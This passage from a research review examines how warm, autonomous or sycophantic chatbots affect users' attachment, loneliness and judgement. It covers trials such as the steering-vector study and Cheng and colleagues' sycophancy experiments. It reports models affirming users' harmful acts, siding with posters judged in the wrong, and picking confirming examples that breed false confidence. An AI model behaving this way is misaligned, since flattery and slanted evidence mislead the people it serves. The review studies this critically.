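All of these experiments concern humanlike features or competence. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) also tested autonomy, running four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In some versions Corion was sentient (able to sense and feel) and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. In others it was autonomous, and it switched itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the last two experiments, the descriptions gave Corion sentience alone, autonomy alone, both or neither.

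Across all the outcomes, sentience had an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. Much of this average comes from questions about whether Corion had a mind, including whether it had feelings. People who had just read that it had feelings were almost certain to say yes. The two descriptions had more similar effects on questions about how people ought to treat AI. In the first pair of experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on whether people thought AI deserved respect and protection from damage (0.44, versus 0.24 for sentience).

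Describing AI as autonomous raised fear more consistently than describing it as sentient. Autonomy strengthened the belief that AI may harm people in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so in only one of three. The effect of autonomy was small, at 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and less in the largest. Sentience increased support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last, while autonomy did not change it in any experiment.

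This is a reason to treat humanlike and agentic features as separate channels. Companies should expect different reactions to making an assistant more expressive and to making it more independent, and combining those reactions could hide both.

Users have trouble separating an AI's sentience from its autonomy. Describing Corion as sentient also made readers think it was more autonomous, and describing it as autonomous made them think it was more sentient, though the first effect was larger. An experiment that changes one feature therefore has to measure both impressions before it can attribute the result to either.

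Corion's autonomy also differs from that of most AI agents because Corion dropped its task for one it preferred, whereas an agent that books a table without asking for approval is still pursuing its user's goal. Some of the fear may be a reaction to disobedience, so these experiments are better evidence about people's ideas of independent machines than about the effect of letting a real assistant send emails.

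### Effects on how people see each other

Humanlike AI might also change how people think about other humans. In *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024), 651 people read about one of three fictitious services: a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, a powerful program for medical diagnosis, or a simple tool that summarises surveys. They then rated people in general on a seven-point dehumanisation scale, with items such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

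The average was 3.12 after participants read about the therapist, 2.92 after the diagnosis program and 2.86 after the survey tool. The therapist average was reliably higher than the other two, which did not reliably differ. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a humanlike feature had more effect than a display of cognitive power. But the effects were small (about 0.2 standard deviations), and responding well to emotions is itself a skill.

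Kim and McGill explain the result as a kind of averaging. Signs of emotion lead people to place a machine closer to humans, and because they still think it has less of a mind than a person does, their idea of a person shifts a little towards the machine. In another experiment, 280 people read an article saying that AI was either very good or poor at understanding emotions, then placed AI and a typical person on a scale from 0 (an object) to 100 (a mature human). Those who read the favourable article put AI at 41 and a person at 78, while the others put them at 27 and 83.

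Because that experiment had no neutral article, its result has another possible explanation. The unfavourable article, which said that AI lacks human empathy and intuition, may have raised readers' opinion of people, and the favourable article may not have lowered it.

A cleaner experiment showed participants a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of its abilities. Those who saw it dance rated it as having more of a mind. They also gave more support to three proposals for treating workers harshly, such as replacing their meals with shakes (an average of 3.04 out of seven, against 2.64 for those who saw parkour).

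The effect of humanlikeness also depended on the robot's capabilities, and superhuman abilities reversed it. When Kim and McGill added that Atlas had X-ray and thermal vision, people who saw it dance dehumanised others less than those who saw it do parkour, presumably because the robot no longer seemed comparable to a person. *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary from the London School of Economics, where Kim works, therefore advises companies to highlight what their AI can do that people can't.

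Some of the experiments measured choices with money at stake. After the articles about emotional ability, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read that AI was good with emotions, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of the others. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human customer-service staff. They were less likely to donate after reading about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant.

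A more ordinary humanlike design had a similar effect. In an experiment from the *Methodological Details Appendix* to the paper, 844 people read about a furniture website and said how many of 5,000 bonus points they would give to charity if they won them. On a site with an AI designer, adding a cartoon mascot and conversational language cut the average from 1,716 points to 1,318. On a site without AI, the mascot made no reliable difference. People made all of these choices minutes after reading or watching something, so the experiments don't show whether regular users of an empathetic chatbot treat shop assistants any worse.

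### Imagined machines and brief chats

People can react differently to reading about an AI than to talking to one. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, people who only imagined an encounter rated artificial partners 0.71 standard deviations below human ones on qualities such as empathy and rapport. People who interacted with a partner showed no reliable difference in their ratings. Imagined encounters also produced a larger gap in how much responsibility people assigned to the partner (0.63 against 0.19), although only three studies of that question used real interaction. Written scenarios may therefore measure what people already believe about AI, including beliefs that a conversation would change.

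Another difficulty with the Corion experiments is that readers accept a written scenario's statement that a machine has feelings, but many users won't believe a real chatbot that says or implies it has them. Pauketat and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine that feels but can't act for itself is hard to imagine, which makes answers about that version harder to interpret.

Live chats avoid these problems but leave out much of what might make a humanlike style matter. In the ten-country research, people chatted by text, on subjects chosen to be harmless, with a chatbot that was new to them. Someone asking about a medical symptom, or talking to a humanlike voice late at night, might respond quite differently. In a few minutes, people also have little chance to find out whether a chatbot gives good advice or to come to depend on it, and some effects appear only after weeks of use.

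## Month-long trials of attachment to chatbots

People's first reactions to a friendly chatbot are a poor guide to how they will feel about it a month later. The best evidence is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some chatbots were relationship-seeking, meaning they tried to build a bond through warmth, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user, while others were cold and formal.

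Every participant talked to the same underlying model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify. The trial therefore comes close to changing a chatbot's humanlike features while holding its capability fixed.

### How a steering vector works

To make a chatbot warmer, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. Telling the chatbot to be warm would have been simpler, but users can undo that by asking it to behave differently, and it is hard to specify in words exactly how warm it should be.

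A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of layers before it chooses the next word. Shifting the numbers in a particular direction can change a trait of the reply, such as its warmth. A steering vector is a list of numbers that gives the direction of the shift. The researchers found and used theirs in four steps:

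1. They had language models write conversations in which the same message received both a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. This produced about 16,000 pairs for training.
2. They searched for a vector that made the warm replies more probable when they added it to the activations at one layer, and the cold replies more probable when they subtracted it. The model itself stayed the same.
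3. They repeated the search for different layers and for a smaller model, and chose the vector that gave the best combination of control over warmth and coherent replies.
4. During the trial, they added the vector to the activations after multiplying it by a number, λ (lambda), that set the strength.

If *h* is the original list of activations and *v* is the vector, the new list is *h* + λ*v*. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose this one had two, 0.8 and −0.3, and the vector was 0.2 and 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the model would continue with 0.9 and −0.05. With λ = −1, it would continue with 0.6 and −0.8. The trial used five values of λ: −1 (the coldest), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest).

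A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

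On most of 12 standard tests, including knowledge, mathematics and coding, the steered model stayed within 2–5% of its ordinary performance. Sycophancy was an exception, rising from 37% to 89% between λ = −1.5 and λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The warmer chatbots were therefore probably more agreeable too, which may explain some of their effects.

### Four weeks of conversation

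The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 people who signed up to one of the five settings. They also randomly assigned whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and whether participants discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British policy debates. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes, and about 90% of participants finished the month. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

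The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All ratings are out of 100.

| Rating | Difference (warm minus cold) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not detectable) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
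| Impression that AI is conscious | 11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

These results support the large-effects version of the claim for humanlike features, at least for attachment and beliefs. People didn't find the warm chatbots more helpful, so perceived usefulness is unlikely to explain the differences. The trial didn't test agentic features, since none of the chatbots could act for its user. It also can't test the comparative version of the claim, because nobody talked to a more capable model.

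### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing a game that is no longer much fun. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking chatbots can separate liking from wanting in a milder way.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so people were tiring of the warm manner and getting used to the cold one. A company that collects ratings after single conversations would see the 11-point advantage and miss most of how much it later shrank.

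Signs of wanting grew. The main one, sadness that the week's conversations were over, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, the feeling of being understood declined for everyone, and faster among users of warm chatbots.

To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, with odds twice as high as after a single conversation. But overall, people did not say goodbye reliably more often to the warm chatbots than to the cold ones, because those who had used the coldest version also did so fairly often. Nearly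 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% in the other groups.

Sadness at an ending is a weak measure of wanting in the addiction researchers' sense, because someone can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling driven to book another. Participants were also paid to attend, so their attendance doesn't show what they would have done by choice. The stated intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting. A month with a warm chatbot raised that intention, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later.

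Memory had less effect than the theory of developing relationships suggests. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked it and little effect on attachment. One possible reason is that warmth makes people feel remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated its memory 13 points higher than the others did.

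### Moderate warmth had the largest effects

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that some people feel at robots that look almost human. Excessive displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off in a similar way. Because the study tested only five settings, the true peak could be some distance from 0.5.

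Commercial models may be moving towards this peak. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the replies were from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year of release. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, which is between the ordinary version and the one with the largest effects.

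If that trend continued at the same rate, typical models would soon pass the peak. But developers have no obvious reason to keep going once users start to dislike the result, and they can change a model's manner quickly. The scores also come from single replies to test prompts, and a company can make its product much warmer or cooler than the underlying model by giving it different instructions.

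### Well-being and beliefs about AI

The warm chatbots briefly improved people's moods. After a conversation, their users felt about 2.5 points more positive than users of cold chatbots, but this advantage shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between warm and cold chatbots in their effects on users' emotional or social health. They measured each with a single score, combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into the two scores. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. The estimates were precise enough to make even a modest average benefit or harm unlikely, but they don't rule out larger effects on a few people or effects that take longer than a month to appear.

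Warmth made no difference to emotional health, but the topic of conversation made a small one. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group did somewhat better and the personal group about the same, so the personal conversations may not have been harmful. That comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to the different trials.

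The trials changed participants' beliefs more than their health. A month with a warm chatbot strengthened participants' belief that AI systems in general, not just the one they had used, are conscious, though most still thought that AI was not conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later, so shorter experiments that use four-minute chats and written scenarios could easily miss the effect.

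### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide the people most likely to have problems, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking for the chatbot and sadness when conversations ended changed over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern they called "decoupled dependency". Another 45% rose on both measures, 18% fell on both, and 14% came to like the chatbot more without becoming sadder.

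The dependency pattern was more common among users of warm chatbots. The researchers expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, which in epidemiology means how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

The number needed to harm was 23, so the two risks differed by 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the paper's other figures, this implies that roughly 25% of warm-chatbot users and 21% of cold-chatbot users showed the pattern. If a million people used the warm chatbots instead of the cold ones, about 43,500 more would show it. The number needed to harm was 11, or about 91,000 extra people per million, when people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

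The classification for this pattern uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped from 71 to 70 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 could count. It isn't a diagnosis of addiction, because it doesn't require that the person lost control of their use, neglected anything or suffered in any way. About a fifth of the people with a cold, formal chatbot also met the definition, and it's unlikely that many of them used it compulsively.

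The pattern is also more likely with warm chatbots because their liking ratings started higher and had further to fall. A user whose rating dropped from 80 to 70 could be in the dependency group and still like the chatbot more than a cold-chatbot user whose rating rose from 55 to 60.

The figure of 43,500 is also uncertain for other reasons. The result only just passed the usual threshold in a one-sided test, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no extra cases to roughly 87,000 per million. The researchers made the comparison model unusually cold, whereas a real user is more likely to be choosing between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one. Participants were also paid to have short conversations with a single model. Outside a trial, people stop using chatbots they dislike and may talk for hours to ones they love.

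### A companion app compared with word games

Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with other chatbots, whereas the trial by Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games from the *New York Times*. Of the 183 people who enrolled, 155 finished, split almost equally between the two activities. After 21 days, the groups showed no detectable difference in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

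After one and two weeks, however, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than people who played word games (1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21 the difference was no longer detectable.

Guingrich and Graziano put most weight on a mediation analysis, which estimates whether one thing affects another through a third. They tested whether wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise Replika, and whether that in turn leads to a bigger reported impact on their social lives. The estimated strengths of these two links were 0.54 and 0.30, which multiply to an indirect effect of 0.16. That is a little over half of the total association between wanting company and social impact (0.29). On this account, companion chatbots affect people's relationships through anthropomorphism.

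The trial can't establish that, because it randomised who used Replika but not who wanted company or who anthropomorphised it. The second link was also just as strong among people who played word games (0.31), so the Replika group differed in the link between wanting company and anthropomorphising the chatbot. The people who most anthropomorphised Replika generally thought it had helped their relationships.

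Two other results count against common fears about companion apps. Participants with poorer mental health, lower self-esteem or more loneliness did not report larger social effects. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, compared with 62% of those who had played the word games.

That last result seems to conflict with the growth in wanting that Kirk and colleagues describe. The most likely explanation is that the two trials measured different things. People can be sad to lose a chatbot and say they would like another, yet not make the effort to open an app once they are no longer paid to. Crosswords may also be more habit-forming than Replika was.

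### Assigned voices and chosen hours

A larger trial by MIT and OpenAI is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

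The voices did affect how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Some of the difference may only reflect the slower pace of speech.

Effects on well-being were much less clear. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time with it, and that this advantage shrank with heavier use. In a later revision, they reported that the assigned conditions did not significantly affect any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

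Comparing people who used a chatbot for the same amount of time can mislead, even in a randomised trial. Suppose a voice makes everyone talk for longer but has no other effect. An average voice user might then talk for six minutes, while a text user who talks for that long is unusually keen. If keen users also tend to be lonelier, the voice will appear to protect people from loneliness. This can happen because random assignment makes the voice and text groups similar overall, but not necessarily the people within them who used the chatbot equally.

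In every condition, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. These associations were small, and they don't establish that heavy use was the cause, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis took account of loneliness at the start, but it can't account for events during the month, such as a bereavement or a break-up, that made someone both lonelier and more talkative. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, but there was no group without a chatbot to show whether it would have fallen anyway.

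The assigned topics provide firmer evidence on another question, which is whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the same trial. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, while preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had smaller effects in the same direction, and non-personal ones had almost none.

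About a third of the participants had the engaging voice, which the researchers had instructed to be more emotionally responsive. Shi and colleagues are therefore not quite right to stress that the result came from an ordinary assistant that nobody had designed to give emotional support. The preferences were also self-reported, and may not match what people do when something goes wrong. Still, the result fits the rise in interest in AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found.

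### New trials in 2026

A French trial provided stronger evidence that a month of chatbot conversations might do harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The others carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and symptoms of depression, reduced life satisfaction, and led people to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that participants nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

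The French trial's result is consistent with the null results for warmth. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, which could be equally harmful or equally harmless, while the French trial compared AI conversations with ordinary life. The French trial also had 12,365 participants, about 80 times as many as finished the Replika trial, so it could detect smaller effects.

It is less clear that AI, rather than spending time each day on one's problems, was the cause. Fréget told *Fortune* that a conversation with AI might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. Writing a diary could do the same. The British trial also points toward this explanation, since people who discussed personal matters did slightly worse than those who debated policy with the same chatbots.

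*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a Canadian trial in which 296 students in their first term at university spent two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a brief daily journal entry. Sam's design drew on research into what makes relationships supportive. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot was no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

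The other student may have helped partly because they could become a friend. Two first-year students can meet for coffee, which Sam could not do however good its replies were. If so, making a chatbot more humanlike wouldn't make it as helpful as another student.

These findings appear to conflict with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies in which companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Timing may explain much of the difference, since an app can relieve loneliness briefly without giving someone more human company. The warm chatbots in the British trial also improved people's moods right after a conversation, but this had no detectable effect on their health at the end of the month.

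### When people stop using AI

The most direct way to test the effects of how much people use AI is to take it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

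Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their emotional state, wider psychological well-being and working hours did not detectably change. Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, this is much better evidence that use affects loneliness than the finding that heavy users are lonelier. It also suggests that the average effect is small.

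How much participants benefited did not depend on how long they had normally spent with AI each day, though a simple link between hours and loneliness would predict that it did. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

The reduction in loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after people could use AI again. That figure needs some caution because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People unwilling to give it up might react differently.

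About 84% of these users used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without ChatGPT, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. AI can therefore affect people's social lives through its usefulness. An assistant that answers questions well can replace a conversation with a colleague even if its user thinks of it only as a tool, and a more capable assistant could replace more of these conversations. ChatGPT's friendly manner may add to the effect, but to find out how much, researchers would have to give some users an equally capable assistant with a plainer manner.

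## Sycophancy and its effects on judgement

The warmer chatbots in the month-long British trial were also more sycophantic, so agreement may explain some of their effects. Other experiments vary warmth and agreement separately, and most suggest that a user's judgement depends more on whether a chatbot takes their side than on how humanlike it sounds.

### Agreeing with a claim and siding with a person

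Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the facts or good judgement warrant. It can be factual, as when a chatbot agrees with a user who says that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's statement but affirms their actions. A test that counts only agreement with stated claims would miss this.

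Factual sycophancy can make people trust a chatbot less. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, participants whose chatbot agreed with false beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time. Their trust in it had fallen by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group. Social sycophancy is harder to notice because people can't look up the answer to questions such as whether it was right to skip a friend's wedding.

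Sycophancy is also hard to tell apart from kindness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that people responded well to one part of sycophancy, excitement, but not to another, obsequiousness. It also linked sycophancy to perceived empathy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticises earlier classifications for leaving out emotional agreement.

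### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. Humans affirmed them 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, which puts the average model at about 88%. If 49% were a relative increase, the average would be 58%.

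That rate counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user did, which were 885 of the median model's 3,027 replies. Chatbots therefore take a side in fewer than a third of their replies, but when they do, it is nearly always the user's.

The other two sets of prompts described worse behaviour. One had 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts with that verdict. The other set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of the acts on which they took a clear position, or very roughly a tenth of all the statements.

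### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of affirmation in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much affirmation changed their ratings on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval.

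| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants whom the AI had affirmed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming AI 6–9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

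These effects are large for a single conversation, but part of them may come from the disapproving replies. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants in earlier tests often took neutral replies as approval. Someone who reads that they behaved badly may become less sure of themselves, which would widen the gap even if affirmation had no effect.

A later experiment with 1,099 people did use a neutral chatbot for comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this result and the earlier one can both be true. Together, they suggest that affirmation has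 a smaller effect when it is compared with a neutral response.

Another problem with the live chat is that nobody knew who had really been at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, preprint, October 2025) explains that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so that people's views could change and the conversations would cause little distress. Some participants were probably in the right. The live chat is good evidence that affirmation changes people's judgement, but only the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had already judged the poster to be in the wrong, give much reason to think it leads them to the wrong conclusion.

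### Humanlike wording made little difference

In the experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether affirmation works better in a humanlike voice. Half of the replies were warm, informal and emotional, and the other half were neutral and machinelike. They varied tone independently of affirmation, so some people read a warm reply that disapproved and others read a machinelike reply that approved.

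Wording had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, and it didn't change the effect of affirmation on either. Given the margins of error, the experiment could have missed an effect of about half a point, but that is small compared with the two-point effect of affirmation. The experiment also tested only one written reply about an imaginary problem. A humanlike manner may matter more to someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months.

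In the experiment with 801 people, everyone read machinelike replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who thought it came from a person rated its integrity 1.09 points higher than the others did and were more willing to return for advice. But the reply did not influence their judgement any more than it influenced the others'.

A warm manner may even make agreement less convincing. In the first experiment, affirmation raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.57 points less when the wording was warm, though this result was only just significant. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a stronger version of this pattern among 224 people. A chatbot that shifted its position towards the user's seemed less authentic and less trustworthy if it also paid compliments, but more authentic and more trustworthy if its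 manner was neutral. Perhaps compliments make people suspect that the agreement is insincere. If so, agreement from a neutral chatbot is riskier because people are more likely to trust it.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts accounted for this effect, while their validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

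*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on opinions about feminism with 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The chatbot moved opinions towards whichever position the researchers had assigned to it. Sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved, but people whose chatbot was sycophantic felt better about the conversation and thought it more persuasive. The evidence on sycophancy is weak because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of it, and the researchers did not assign it at random.

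### How agreement creates false confidence

Agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical person who doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. Bayes' rule describes how such a person should respond to an answer:

New odds = old odds × (chance of that answer if I am right ÷ chance of that answer if I am wrong)

Suppose a user is 60% sure that a colleague is trying to undermine them, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. They ask a chatbot three times, in slightly different ways, and it agrees each time. If the user assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when they are right as when they are wrong, each answer doubles the odds, to 3, then 6, then 12. Their confidence rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

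But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the user was right, the fraction in the formula is 1, so the user has learned nothing and should still be 60% sure. Most chatbots are not that extreme. If one agrees with users 90% of the time when they are right and 70% of the time when they are wrong, three separate agreements justify raising the user's confidence to 76%. The user has learned something, but is still far too confident at 92%.

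Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, apply this reasoning to chatbots that offer evidence as well as agreement. An unbiased source draws its examples from the world. A sycophantic one draws them from the user's own hypothesis, so each example is just what the user would expect to see if they were right. Writing *h* for a hypothesis, *d*₀ for what users knew at the start and *d*₁ for the chatbot's example, Batista and Griffiths prove that

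average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

If many users each propose a hypothesis, choosing in proportion to how strongly the initial evidence supports each one, the chatbot's example leaves their average belief in any hypothesis unchanged. As a group, they get no closer to the truth. But each user who keeps receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis becomes steadily more certain of it. This happens because users mistake the examples for independent evidence, and it doesn't require wishful thinking.

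In a game designed to test the idea, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed another set of numbers that fitted the rule. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", the set 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm the guess, while 2, 8, 14 would refute it.

Only 5.9% of people who played with the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. When the researchers told the chatbot to pick examples that fitted the user's guess, the results were similar to those with the ordinary chatbot, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

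Praise was not the main problem. The researchers told one version to make people feel intelligent and correct, but gave it no instructions about which numbers to show, and its discovery rate was 11.8%. That fits the evidence on wording, since even a chatbot with no warmth can mislead people by its choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot could have interpreted a person's guess as a request for examples that fit, so it may not have been trying to please anyone.

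The theory depends on people not noticing the bias, and often they don't. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and affirmation had more effect on those who thought the chatbot was objective. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Sycophantic advice doesn't always entrench people's views, however. Human Progress, a website, quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings. The AI used flattering language and gave more considerations for the side each user already favoured. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to most experts' predictions. This may be because even a slanted answer can contain points the user hadn't thought of, though a number game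 with one hidden rule leaves little room for that.

### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems 12 times over three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest used no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side.

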